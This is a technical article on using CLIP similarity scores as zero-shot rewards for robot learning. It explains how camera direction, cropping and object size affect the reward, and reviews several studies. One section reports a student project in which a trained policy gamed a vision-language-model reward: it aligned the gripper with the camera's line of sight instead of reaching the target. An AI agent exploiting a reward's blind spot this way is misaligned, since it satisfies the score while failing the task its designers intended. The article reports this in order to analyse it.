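# How camera viewpoint, cropping and object size affect zero-shot CLIP rewards for robots

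## How a camera image becomes a CLIP reward

A CLIP reward is a score for training robots that measures how closely the current camera image matches a sentence describing the goal, such as "a robot gripper touching a red ball". The score comes from CLIP, a model of images and text that OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers use it to specify a new task with one sentence instead of programming a reward by hand. Because CLIP scores an image, they also have to choose where to place the camera and how much of the image to keep.

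Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting a little less. The simplest reward for a robot is 1 when it has completed the task and 0 otherwise. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *FuRL* that such a sparse reward makes training harder, because an arm that moves at random may never touch the target and would then have nothing to learn from. An engineer can instead reward the arm at every step for reducing the distance between gripper and target, but this requires exact positions, which are available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A CLIP reward also gives a number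 at every step, but it needs only an image and a sentence.

### One vector per image

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step compared every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, or about a billion comparisons. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of the mismatched ones.

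CLIP's image and text encoders each turn their input into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding, and both embeddings lie in the same space. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by both vector lengths. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but in practice the range is much narrower. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which used CLIP to grade image captions, found no negative values and mostly values between 0 and about 0.4.

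A common version of the model, ViT-B/32, takes a square image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid of patches, each 32 pixels wide. Twelve layers exchange information among the patches, and the network then outputs a single vector of 512 numbers for the whole image. The input has about 150,000 colour values, so the vector loses most of the detail and keeps what helped in training to tell one caption from thousands of others. Captions mostly name the things in a picture and rarely give the distances between them, such as four centimetres between a gripper and a ball. Radford and colleagues also cropped the training images at random while keeping the same text, which if anything would have taught the encoder to disregard small shifts in position.

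### The formula with the camera written in

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as the cosine between the embedding of the goal sentence and the embedding of ψ(s), where ψ is a function that turns the state s into an image. "Zero-shot" means that they used CLIP as it was, with no further training on the task or on pictures of the robot. Written out in full, the reward is

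R(s) = cos( text embedding of the goal, image embedding of crop(render(s, camera)) )

*Camera* stands for the camera's position, direction and field of view. *Render* draws the scene, with its colours, textures and lighting. *Crop* cuts out part of the picture and resizes it to fit the encoder. A person sets all of these. The usual notation includes them in ψ, which is correct while the set-up stays fixed, because the image then depends only on the state. However, this notation makes the reward look like a property of the model and the sentence. Two laboratories that use the same robot, CLIP model and sentence but different camera positions are training on different reward functions.

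*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots embeddings of images from five tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, with each task shown from three viewpoints. The embeddings cluster by viewpoint rather than by task. An agent that trains under one fixed camera only compares images from that camera, so an offset common to all of them doesn't affect what it learns. Viewpoint does cause problems, however, when the camera moves during the task, when someone reuses one camera's success threshold for another, or when the view leaves little difference between near and far.

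Take a simulated arm that has to reach a red ball. The state is a list of joint angles plus the position of the ball, and at the start the gripper is 40 cm away. The simulator draws this state from a camera in front of the table, as an image of 640 by 480 pixels. The crop keeps the central 480 by 480 pixels and shrinks them to 224 by 224. The image encoder turns the result into 512 numbers. The text encoder has already done the same for "a robot gripper touching a red ball", once, before training began. The cosine between the two is, say, 0.231, and that is the reward for this step. Suppose that the scores at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 cm come out as follows (the numbers are invented, but they are of a realistic size):

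| Distance to the ball | 40 cm | 30 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP reward | 0.231 | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.251 |

During training, Rocamonde and colleagues store the agent's recent experience, pass the images through CLIP in batches, attach the resulting rewards and then run a standard learning algorithm. The policy does not need to use the image. In some of Fu and colleagues' experiments, it received the simulator's state directly, so the image affected learning only through the reward.

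Many studies change the basic formula but still start from the same cropped image. Fu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues add a weighted CLIP score to the sparse reward for completing the task. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, compares the image with several goal sentences at once, converts the similarities into probabilities and gives a reward of 1 only if the correct sentence's probability passes a threshold. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, that uses a second, neutral sentence to filter the image embedding.

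### Measuring whether the reward is right

Checking a CLIP reward requires a ground-truth reward, which comes from the simulator's true state or from human labels. The most direct test is correlation with the true distance. In the reaching example, the correlation between score and closeness is 0.93. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, is 0.90 rather than 1 because the scores at 30 and 20 cm are in the wrong order.

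For real robots the true distance is often missing, so Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use time instead in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. Their Value-Order Correlation is the rank correlation between predicted progress and frame order in a video of an expert doing the task, which assumes that later frames are closer to success. They mention poorly placed cameras as one reason a video may get a low correlation, so a bad result can be due to the view as much as the model.

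A second measure is the share of forward steps that get a higher score, which is three out of four in the example. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six episodes from five simulated tasks, with images at 0, 33, 66 and 100% completion. A forward step counted as correct if its reward was above 0.001. The paper's CLIP score was correct on 13 of 18 steps, compared with 12 of 18 for the best method that first had a model describe the image in words. The CLIP score was also correct on all six direct jumps from start to finish, but it rose at every step in only two of the six episodes.

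The six out of six result is somewhat suspect. Zhang and colleagues take 0.7 times the similarity to the goal sentence and subtract 0.3 times the similarity to the first image of the episode, instead of using the plain cosine. The first image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so any later image that looks different scores better on the second term, whichever way the robot moved. If the similarity to the first image falls to 0.95, the gain is 0.015, which is fifteen times the threshold. The similarity to the goal sentence could then fall by almost 0.02 and the jump in reward would still exceed the threshold.

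The third measure is the success rate of a policy trained on the reward. This is the result people ultimately care about, but it depends on more than the quality of the reward. As Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a policy can fail despite a good reward if the learning algorithm optimizes that reward poorly, and it can succeed despite a bad one. For example, if the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake only shows once A is out of reach. When a study adds the CLIP score to a reward that already contains the true task outcome, the success is also partly due to that other reward.

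Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure that requires no training, the EPIC distance (for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It compares two reward functions over a chosen set of transitions from one state to the next. It first removes from each any "shaping" bonus of a kind that cannot change which policy is best, and then takes the Pearson correlation ρ of what remains. Rocamonde and colleagues worked out the case of goal tasks, where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 everywhere else. There the first step only subtracts a constant, which correlation ignores anyway, and the distance becomes

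EPIC = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfectly reversed one. A correlation of 0.6 gives a distance of √0.4 / √2, or about 0.45, which is more than halfway from a perfect correlation to none.

The EPIC distance depends on which states are included in the comparison, so values from different sets of states are not directly comparable. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong function, but the constants in that proof are large. For a task with a 0-or-1 reward whose goal the best policy reliably reaches, the limit is informative only at distances below about 1/16. A distance of 0.45 therefore guarantees nothing, though Rocamonde and colleagues found the EPIC distance a useful indicator because it correlated with how well the trained policies performed.

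### A correct peak without a usable slope

For a goal task, the correlation inside EPIC depends on the gap between the average score in goal states and the average score in all other states, relative to the overall spread of scores. In the reaching example, these averages are 0.251 and 0.236, the correlation is 0.84 and the EPIC distance is 0.29. Shuffling the four scores for 40, 30, 20 and 10 cm leaves the EPIC distance at 0.29, even though their order affects how well they guide the arm to the ball.

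A reward can therefore have its maximum in the right place and still be of little help. Rocamonde and colleagues found this in MountainCar, a standard toy problem in which a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. With the default, rather abstract drawing, the CLIP reward had roughly the right maximum but was "poorly shaped" on the way to it, as Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) put it in *VLM-RM*. Training failed, but it worked once the researchers had drawn the scene with more realistic textures and applied their regularization.

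An agent learns by trying small variations on what it already does and keeping those that score better, so it needs the reward to differ between the states it actually visits. In the example, the reward per step is 0.251 at the ball and 0.236 at 30 cm away, so the best possible policy goes to the ball. But an arm that hovers around 30 cm and occasionally strays to 20 cm gets only 0.234 there. Unless a trial happens to carry the arm past this dip, the agent never finds that moving closer to the ball can raise the reward.

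Multiplying all the scores by a hundred fixes their small range, but no rescaling can fix a bad ratio between the change caused by progress and the change caused by everything else in the picture. In the example, the score rises by 0.020 over 40 cm, or 0.0005 per centimetre. If a different bend of the elbow changes the score by 0.005, it has the same effect as ten centimetres of progress.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward which ranks every pair of a language model's answers correctly can still lead to extremely slow learning if it gives nearly the same score to the answers the model is likely to produce. The minimum time for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem does not cover robot arms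 with continuous movements, but the mechanism, a reward that is nearly flat around the learner's current behavior, carries over well enough.

Zhou and colleagues computed rewards along the path of an expert policy pressing a button, and the signal often wavered or fell as the arm got closer. Fu and colleagues trained policies with a reward of this kind on two Meta-World tasks, closing a window and opening a door. In the window task, the gripper moved up to the window and stopped without touching the handle. In the door task, it got stuck where it would have been after opening the door, also without having touched the handle. Sometimes the score peaks too early. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) scored a series of images against the sentence "yellow object close to a blue object", and the score rose as the objects approached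 each other but dipped in the image where they were closest.

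## How distance and cropping set the object's size in the encoder

The last few centimetres of movement in a task often span only a few pixels in the image that CLIP receives, which is one possible reason for a score to flatten or dip near the goal. The number of pixels depends on the camera's lens and distance, and on how the software shrinks and crops the frame.

### From centimetres to pixels

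For an ordinary camera, or a simulated one, an object facing the lens has a width in the image of

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width / distance

The focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. An image 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has a focal length of 320 / tan 30°, or 554 pixels. In that image, a ball 5 cm across and one metre away is 28 pixels wide. At two metres it is 14 pixels wide and covers a quarter as much area.

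Narrowing the field of view from 60° to 32° doubles the focal length, which doubles the ball's width in the image. Cropping to the middle half of the picture's width and height and enlarging the result gives the same framing, but with fewer real pixels. Moving the camera closer also changes the relative sizes of near and far objects. If the gripper is 20 cm nearer to the camera than the ball, a centimetre of gripper looks 1.25 times as wide as a centimetre of ball when the ball is one metre from the camera, and 1.67 times as wide when the ball is half a metre away. Two laboratories can therefore match the ball's size and still give CLIP different pictures of the arm.

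### What the standard crop removes

CLIP's image encoder needs a square input, and most cameras produce a rectangle. OpenCLIP, a widely used open-source version of CLIP, shrinks the frame until its shorter side measures 224 pixels and then keeps the central square. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard procedure, and a copy of the OpenCLIP code on Hugging Face does the same by default. The software's documentation, Mintlify's *PreprocessCfg*, lists two alternatives: fit the longer side and pad the rest with grey, or squash the whole frame into a square.

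By default, a frame of 640 by 480 pixels shrinks to about 299 by 224, and the crop then removes some 37 columns on each side. That is a quarter of the original width. A ball 300 pixels from the middle of the frame is plainly visible in a video of the episode and missing from the image that CLIP scores. A widescreen frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels loses 44% of its width. For the 5 cm ball at one metre, the three options work out as follows:

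| Treatment of a 640 × 480 frame | Size of the ball in the encoder | Share of the frame kept |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the shorter side, crop the centre (default) | 13 × 13 pixels | 75% |
| Fit the longer side, pad with grey | 10 × 10 pixels | 100% |
| Squash into a square | 10 × 13 pixels | 100%, distorted |

A simulator can avoid the choice by rendering square images. Readers of papers on CLIP rewards cannot always check what was done to the images. For example, Zhang and colleagues planned to release the code for *Reward-Zero* only after peer review, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the sides of their frames were cropped.

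Even when the crop keeps an object, a model may recognize it less reliably near the edge of the picture. Chew and colleagues tested this with 418 photographs of an object on, under or beside a table or chair. Each model had to choose between captions naming one object, the other, both, or something else. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 chose correctly in 62.9% of the photographs with the object on top, near the middle of the picture, and in 31.9% of the rest. All 17 models tested did better when the object was on top.

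In photographs, an object's position can vary along with other things, such as whether table legs are in front of it, so Chew and colleagues also pasted small pictures of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds. For objects one patch wide, the same model scored 19.1% in the centre and 15.7% in the outer ring. This gap is much smaller than in the photographs, though accuracy was also lower to begin with and had less room to fall. Keeping the object near the middle of a robot's camera view is sensible, but making it larger probably matters more.

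### From 49 patches to one vector

ViT-B/32 turns the 3,072 colour values in each of its 49 patches into a vector of 768 numbers. The network also carries an extra vector, the class token, which doesn't represent any one part of the image. Each layer updates the class token with a weighted average of information from the patches and the class token itself. These attention weights add up to 1 and depend on the content of the image. After the last layer, the network drops the patch vectors and converts the class token into the embedding. This step from many vectors to one is called pooling.

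A simplified encoder shows why a small object has little influence on the embedding. If the encoder has only one layer and weights all patches equally, the embedding is the average of 49 patch vectors. When an object moves within one patch, only that patch's vector changes, and the average moves by 1/49 as much, or about 2%. A drawer front that slides across twelve patches can move the average twelve times as far if the patch vectors all change by similar amounts and in similar directions.

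The real encoder has twelve layers and unequal weights, so a small but striking object could get more weight than its share of the image. In practice, large objects tend to get more weight. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) added up the class token's attention in 8,000 images, each with one large and two small objects, and found that the large object received more of it.

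Pooling also seems to explain part of the encoder's trouble with objects near the edges. In one example, Chew and colleagues broke down a photograph's embedding into a weighted list of words. When the dog was in the middle of the picture, "dog" was among the top three words, although "table" had more than three times its weight. "Dog" dropped out of the top eight when the animal was at the edge. The patch vectors still attended to off-centre objects, however, so the information still reached the last layer. The researchers then stopped the class token from attending to itself in that layer, so that it drew only on the patches. This raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32 on off-centre photographs from 31.9% to 49.2%. The larger ViT-L/14 gained less than one point, so the explanation may fit small encoders best.

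An object that dominates an image can also weaken CLIP's response to the others. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), maps of CLIP's response to the word "person" barely highlighted the people in pictures dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus. The response fell outside the vehicle, in odd places. The arm may well have the same effect in a robot's camera images.

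### How strongly CLIP favours large objects

Abbasi and colleagues measured the encoder's preference for large objects. They rendered images of two to five everyday objects, one much larger than the rest, and varied the large object's position so that position could not explain the result. They compared each image's embedding with embeddings of single objects to find the closest match. In images of four objects, OpenAI's CLIP matched the large one in 65% of cases and the small ones in 17%, 9% and 9%. These percentages are consistent with 15, 4, 2 and 2 cases out of 23, so the sample may be very small.

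The result on real photographs is weaker but more relevant to rewards, because one version of that test compared the image with text (the objects' names), as a CLIP reward does. The largest object came first in 51% of cases, and the other three in 25%, 14% and 10%. With an encoder that had no preference, each object would come first in 25% of cases.

A small object leaves some trace in the embedding. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* describes simple classifiers trained to name each object from the embedding alone. For images of four objects encoded with ViT-B/32, the classifiers named the large object every time and each small one about 22% of the time, compared with 1.4% for guessing among the 72 kinds of object. A zero-shot reward cannot make full use of that trace because it compares the embedding with one fixed sentence and has no classifier trained to look for the object.

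Other tests also found that CLIP does worse on smaller objects. *Generalized Decoupled Learning for Enhancing Open-Vocabulary Dense Perception* (2025) used CLIP in a system that finds objects in photographs. Average precision, a score that penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, was 15.6 for small objects, 28.2 for medium ones and 35.6 for large ones. Adapting CLIP to the task raised all three scores by 9 or 10 points, leaving the gap between small and large objects almost unchanged.

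Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi ran the best test of scale and cropping as separate factors in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025). They used an image generator to place 33 kinds of object, from elephants to dishwashers, in front of 20 backgrounds. For the scale test, the generator extended each picture outwards, up to eightfold, keeping the object in the centre. For the crop test, they kept the central 60% to 90% of each picture's area and enlarged it. Each model then had to pick the right label out of 1,000.

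| Model (OpenAI) | Original framing | Object made smaller | Mild centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 22.1% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 25.0% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 28.3% | 57.4% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 57.6% | 31.8% | 58.4% |

All 18 models in the study lost 25 to 32 points of accuracy when the object shrank. The mild crop raised the accuracy of 15 models, by at most 3.6 points, and slightly lowered that of the other three. The crop's smaller effect is unsurprising because the objects were already prominent and it magnified them by less than 1.3 times. A robot's camera often captures a small object in a wide scene, where a crop could help more.

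When the object was small, the background also caused a larger share of the models' errors. Agarwal and colleagues checked which image regions had driven each wrong answer. For ViT-B/32, the background accounted for 14.0% of the errors at the original size and 38.2% after shrinking. In one example, an elephant on a railway track was classified as a "freight car" once it was small enough. The scale test cannot fully separate the effect of object size from that of added background, because shrinking the object also brings more background into the picture. Both changes also happen together when a robot's camera moves back.

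### A drawer and a peg

*Reward-Zero* is the study that most directly connects object size with a CLIP reward for robots. Zhang and colleagues took six successful episodes from ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Two showed a robot opening a cabinet drawer, and the other four showed a four-legged robot walking to a target, an arm pushing a cube, an arm inserting a peg into a hole and an arm stacking one cube on another. Each goal sentence described the finished state, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open", and the encoder was ViT-B/32.

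The total of 13 correct forward steps out of 18 does not show how the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues describe the curves for the drawer and the walking robot as rising reliably, and those for peg insertion and cube stacking as having a smaller range. They conclude that signal quality "correlates with visual saliency", meaning how much the finished state stands out from the initial one.

The test used only 24 images, too few to be strong evidence. A score that rose or fell at random would get at least 13 of the 18 steps right about one time in twenty. Even that figure overstates the result, because the penalty for resembling the first image favors the first step of each episode. The account of the tasks also does not quite match the totals. The drawer and the walking robot make up three episodes, but the paper reports only two of six in which the score rose at every step.

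The study also did not vary object size on its own. A drawer and a peg also differ in how far they move, how much the gripper hides them, how often they appear in captions and how easily a sentence describes the result. To isolate size, the researchers would have had to render the same peg insertion from several distances. They showed the training benefit on the walking robot, where they added the CLIP score to a hand-written reward, so that result is little evidence about small objects.

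The peg's size makes the explanation plausible. It is about 2 cm across, which is roughly 7 pixels of the 224-pixel width of CLIP's input. The picture therefore spans about 64 cm at that distance, and a single 32-pixel patch covers 9 cm. A square of 7 by 7 pixels makes up 0.1% of the image and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, fits inside one patch, though it would straddle a border between patches in about a third of random positions. The whole peg covers more than this because it is longer than it is thick, but the final push into the hole may change no more than a patch or two.

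Movement within a patch can still affect the encoder, because the patch's vector depends on all of its pixels. But to raise the reward, the change has to persist through twelve layers and the pooling, and then happen to point towards the goal sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest ViT-B/16, which has patches 16 pixels wide. The peg would still fit inside one of them, and in Agarwal and colleagues' scale test that encoder scored only three points more than ViT-B/32.

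### What a closer crop can add

Cropping the peg image to a quarter of its width and enlarging the result to 224 pixels makes the peg 28 pixels across instead of 7. The square it occupies covers 1.6% of the image instead of 0.1%. The peg is still narrower than a patch, but it will nearly always overlap at least two patches.

How much detail this adds depends on where the crop comes from. A crop from the 224-pixel image contains only 56 by 56 pixels, and enlarging it spreads the same information over more patches. That might still help, since the peg would have a larger share in the pooling. If the crop comes from the original 480-pixel frame, the peg is 15 real pixels across. For all 28 pixels across the peg to be real, the simulator has to render the scene at 896 pixels or more.

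*Look Where It Matters* (2026) illustrates the detail gained by cropping with a model that answers questions about images. Text that was illegible in the low-resolution input became readable in a crop from the high-resolution original, and the model then answered correctly. That model was generative, unlike CLIP, but cropping gives an object more input pixels in the same way for both. Rendering a larger image without cropping it has almost no effect, because the preprocessing shrinks it again. *CIVET* (2025), a study of how well such models recognise the properties and positions of objects, enlarged its images from 336 to 1,344 pixels and found a negligible effect on CLIP. Making the objects smaller lowered accuracy in most cases.

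Even the enlarged peg may be too small. ViT-B/32 classified pasted objects correctly only 19% of the time when they were 32 pixels wide, which is slightly wider than the peg after the crop. Some of those pictures, such as plates of food shrunk to 32 pixels, would be hard for a person too, and a reward can be useful without correct classification as long as its score changes in the right direction. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a fourfold crop solves the problem.

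A clean test on a robot would crop the frames of one recorded episode by different amounts and compare the reward from each crop with the true distance. This would need no training. The closest robot experiment, in *EgoThumb* (2026), is less clear. It used a camera-based policy to control an extra robotic thumb that helps its wearer grasp and hold things. The policy succeeded 70% of the time when the images were cropped around the hand and the object, but never without the crop.

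The failure could have come from removing the crop or from changing the encoder. The paper takes it as proof that the crop is indispensable, but the version without a crop also replaced CLIP with ResNet34, an older type of image network, because CLIP could not take the full frame of 240 by 320 pixels. Squashing or padding the frame to 224 by 224 would have let the researchers keep CLIP and change only the crop. The policy was also trained on the images, so it could learn to use whatever detail they contained, while a zero-shot reward has to use the embedding without further training.

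### What a tight crop leaves out

A reward can only guide the gripper towards the ball while the image shows them both, or at least shows something that changes as they approach each other. At a quarter of the original width, the crop around the peg spans 16 cm. An arm that starts 40 cm away is outside the crop, so moving it closer changes neither the image nor the reward until the arm comes into view. The crop may still have improved the reward's slope over the last few centimetres.

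If a fixed view has to include a 40 cm approach across the picture, a 5 cm ball can take up at most an eighth of the image's width, whatever the lens or camera distance. In a 224-pixel input, that is 28 pixels, and a square around the ball covers 1.6% of the area. An encoder with a 336-pixel input shows the ball in more detail, at 42 pixels wide, but the ball's share of the image stays the same.

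*RynnVLA-001* (2025) tested a robot that picked up strawberries using a front camera and a wrist camera. With the front camera covered, the robot succeeded in four out of five attempts when the target started in the wrist camera's view, and in none when it started outside that view. These few trials again tested a trained policy, not a reward, but a reward calculated from the wrist camera could not have scored a strawberry outside its view either.

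A person or program can instead move the crop to follow the object. The object then stays large, but the image no longer shows where it is in the room. For example, *Reward-Zero* uses the goal "The cube is at the target position". In a crop centred on the cube, the cube looks much the same wherever the arm pushes it, and the image shows progress only when the target marker appears at its edge. If the crop's magnification also changes, the score can rise or fall even when the cube doesn't move.

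Finally, a tight crop removes surroundings that CLIP may need to recognise the object. CLIP's reliance on surroundings led it to label a small elephant as a freight car, but it helps when the surroundings fit the object, as with a boat on water. In a tight enough crop, a drawer front is just a flat panel, and only the cabinet around it shows whether the drawer is open. Agarwal and colleagues' crops kept at least 60% of the picture, so their good results do not extend to a crop that keeps a sixteenth of it.

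## How the camera's direction decides which movements the reward can see

The camera's direction determines how far the gripper and the ball move across the picture when the arm moves, while distance and cropping determine how large they appear. A sideways movement may cross a large part of the image, but an equally long movement straight towards the lens hardly changes it.

### Five centimetres in different directions

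Suppose a ball is one metre from a camera with a focal length of 300 pixels, which gives a field of view of about 41° if the picture is CLIP's 224-pixel input. A gripper 5 cm to the left of the ball appears 300 × 0.05 / 1 = 15 pixels away from it, about half the width of a ViT-B/32 patch. A gripper 5 cm in front of the ball, on the line from the lens to the ball, appears 0 pixels away. It looks only about 5% larger than it would beside the ball, because it is 95 cm from the lens instead of a metre. If the gripper is 10 cm wide, its image grows from 30 pixels to 31.6, so each edge moves by less than a pixel.

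All the points along one line of sight land on the same point of the image, which researchers call depth ambiguity. Every camera therefore has a direction in which movement doesn't shift a point in the image, and moving the camera only changes which direction that is. The table gives the shift in the image for a 5 cm movement away from the ball, with each camera one metre from the ball.

| Camera | Left or right | Forwards or backwards | Up or down |
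|---|---|---|---|
| Front, level | 15 pixels | 0 | 15 |
| Left side, level | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Overhead | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Front, looking down at 45° | 15 | 10–11 | 10–11 |

The tilted camera has no zero in its row, but it also has a blind direction, which runs diagonally. A gripper 5 cm above the ball and 5 cm nearer to the front is about 7 cm from the ball, yet overlaps it in the image. An image has two coordinates and a position in space has three, so a single image always leaves one dimension out. The tilted camera works better for objects that rest on a table, because their height is already known.

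The missing coordinate can determine whether a task is complete, as well as how precisely it was done. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it can look similar in an image, although only the first is a finished stack.

Images contain other signs of depth. A gripper in front of the ball covers part of it, a gripper behind the ball is partly covered, and shadows shift on the table. These signs help a CLIP reward only if they move the image embedding towards that of the goal sentence, and they may not. For example, a gripper that blocks the view of the "red ball" could lower the score, but a gripper holding the ball also hides much of it.

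### A camera for each spatial relation

One early solution, from Mahmoudieh and colleagues, was to use a different camera for each kind of goal. They had first tried the plain dot product of CLIP's image and text embeddings as a reward. This worked for an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged at its lower end that must be kept upright. The score rose as the pole approached the vertical from either side. On a harder version with two poles joined end to end, a policy trained on the CLIP score did slightly better than one trained on the simulator's own reward, averaged over three runs. The researchers suspect this is because nobody had tuned the simulator's reward for learning from images.

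The same CLIP reward failed on all three tasks with robot arms: pushing a blue puck close to a yellow one, stacking a yellow block on a red one, and placing a yellow block to the right of a red one. The dip in the score when two objects were closest, mentioned earlier, comes from the same paper.

Depth ambiguity is probably not the main reason for these failures. A camera facing the plane of a pendulum's swing shows all of its movement, but the arm tasks also used what the paper calls a planar setup, which should have made them easier to capture in one picture too. Mahmoudieh and colleagues blame CLIP's inability to distinguish spatial relationships between objects. A good camera direction makes the relevant movement visible in the image, but the reward also depends on whether the encoder's output changes with that movement.

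Their replacement used CLIP only to find each object. They applied Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the image regions that most increase a network's score for a given label. With the label "red block", the heatmap was brightest on the red block, and the position of the brightest pixel served as the block's coordinates. Simple rules then turned the coordinates into a sentence, with a prescribed camera for each relation:

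| Relation | Camera | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Left of, right of, in between | Front | Compare horizontal positions |
| On top of, below | Front | Nearly equal horizontal positions, one object slightly higher |
| In front of, behind | Left side | Compare horizontal positions |
| Close to, inside | Front, tilted down 45° | Distance in the image below a threshold |

The front camera cannot show whether one block is in front of another, because that difference lies along its line of sight. From the left side, the same difference runs across the picture. "Close to" requires closeness in both horizontal directions, and a level camera at the front or side shows only one of them. The tilted camera shows both. It can also see into a container, which helps with "inside", a relation that has a much smaller threshold.

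At 45°, the tilted view still makes a front-to-back gap look about 71% as long as an equal left-to-right gap. A threshold that allows a 5 cm sideways error therefore allows an error of about 7 cm in depth.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues used these rules to label images of random arm movements, then trained a new CLIP-style model on the labelled images. The reward was 1 when the goal sentence fitted the image better than the competing sentences did, and 0 otherwise. On all three arm tasks, policies trained on this reward did as well as policies trained on the objects' true positions. The researchers call their method zero-shot because nobody had to supply rewards or demonstrations, but unlike plain CLIP, their final model was trained on images of the robot's scene. The model learned "left of" and "behind" from the rules and the choice of cameras.

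*Affordance-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Visual Prompting* (2024) uses an overhead camera to calculate the robot's two horizontal coordinates and a side camera to calculate its height. The cameras face different directions, so movement in any direction is visible to at least one of them. The reward depends on the distance from the robot's calculated position to the next point on a route planned by GPT-4o, a generative model from OpenAI.

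### A policy that lined up with the camera

In 2025, a student project at Stanford University tested what happens when an agent trains on a reward that can't detect movement in one direction. The task was FetchReach, in which a simulated arm must move its gripper to a red sphere. The reward was a number that Gemma-3, a generative vision-language model from Google, output when given an image of the scene.

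Before any training, the students compared Gemma-3's answers with the true distance between gripper and sphere. The correlation between reward and closeness was 0.6 when the gripper and sphere were separated only in directions parallel to the image, −0.2 when they were separated only in depth, and 0.1 for random positions.

The students then trained a policy on this reward and tested it with 100 random targets. More than 80% of the episodes ended with the gripper in a narrow corridor around the line from the camera through the sphere. Only 7% succeeded by ending within 5 cm of the sphere. The policy had learned to line up the gripper with the sphere in the camera's view, but mostly not to reach it.

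To fix this, the students added a second camera. Half of the simulated robots training in parallel received their rewards from a front view and half from a side view. The success rate rose to 41%, and 95% of episodes ended within 12 cm of the sphere. Both views were fixed, although the students describe this as randomizing the camera angle.

Two cameras were enough to make a difference because they view the sphere from different directions. With the cameras from the earlier table, a gripper 10 cm in front of the sphere appears right on it in the front view but 30 pixels away in the side view. If the policy can't tell which camera the reward uses, the best place on average is where the two lines of sight cross, at the sphere.

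The project is good evidence that an agent can find and exploit a blind direction, but weaker evidence about how badly the model judged depth. The students' prompt told Gemma-3 to give the negative distance *in pixels* between the gripper and the sphere. It added that if the sphere is not visible, it must be behind the gripper, so the gripper is probably close. Under these instructions, a gripper anywhere on the line between the camera and the sphere should get close to the full reward. The policy may therefore have exploited the instructions as much as the model's poor depth judgment.

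Depth ambiguity also cannot explain why the correlation was only 0.1 at random positions. If errors are spread evenly in all directions, even a measure that ignores depth should correlate at about 0.8 with the true distance, because two of the three directions remain visible. Gemma-3's answers at random positions must have been wrong for other reasons as well, unless the sample was too small to give a reliable figure.

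The students looked for this exploitation only in FetchReach, where training took about 35 hours, which limited the number of runs. Their report also gives the original policy's success rate as 7% in two places and 0% in another. The most important limitation here is that they did not train a policy on a CLIP reward in FetchReach. They expected CLIP to have the same weakness, which is reasonable because the blind direction comes from the camera. But an agent can only settle on the camera's line of sight if the reward guides it there, and a CLIP score may be too noisy to do that.

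### The same task from several cameras

In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025), Roy, Barbeau and colleagues ran one of the closest things to a controlled camera test of a CLIP-type reward. They used SigLIP2, a later Google model that also matches images with text, to score expert runs of three Meta-World tasks from three cameras, with 50 runs per task. The table gives the Value-Order Correlation, the rank correlation between score and time, for SigLIP2 without further training.

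| Task | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Mean score of all views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | −0.73 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.56 |
| Open a drawer | −0.57 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.29 |
| Open a door | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

The camera made a large difference. During a successful run of the drawer task, the score mostly fell in one view and tended to rise in another. But none of the three cameras produced a good reward for any task. The highest correlation was only 0.30, and the button's score fell over time from every camera.

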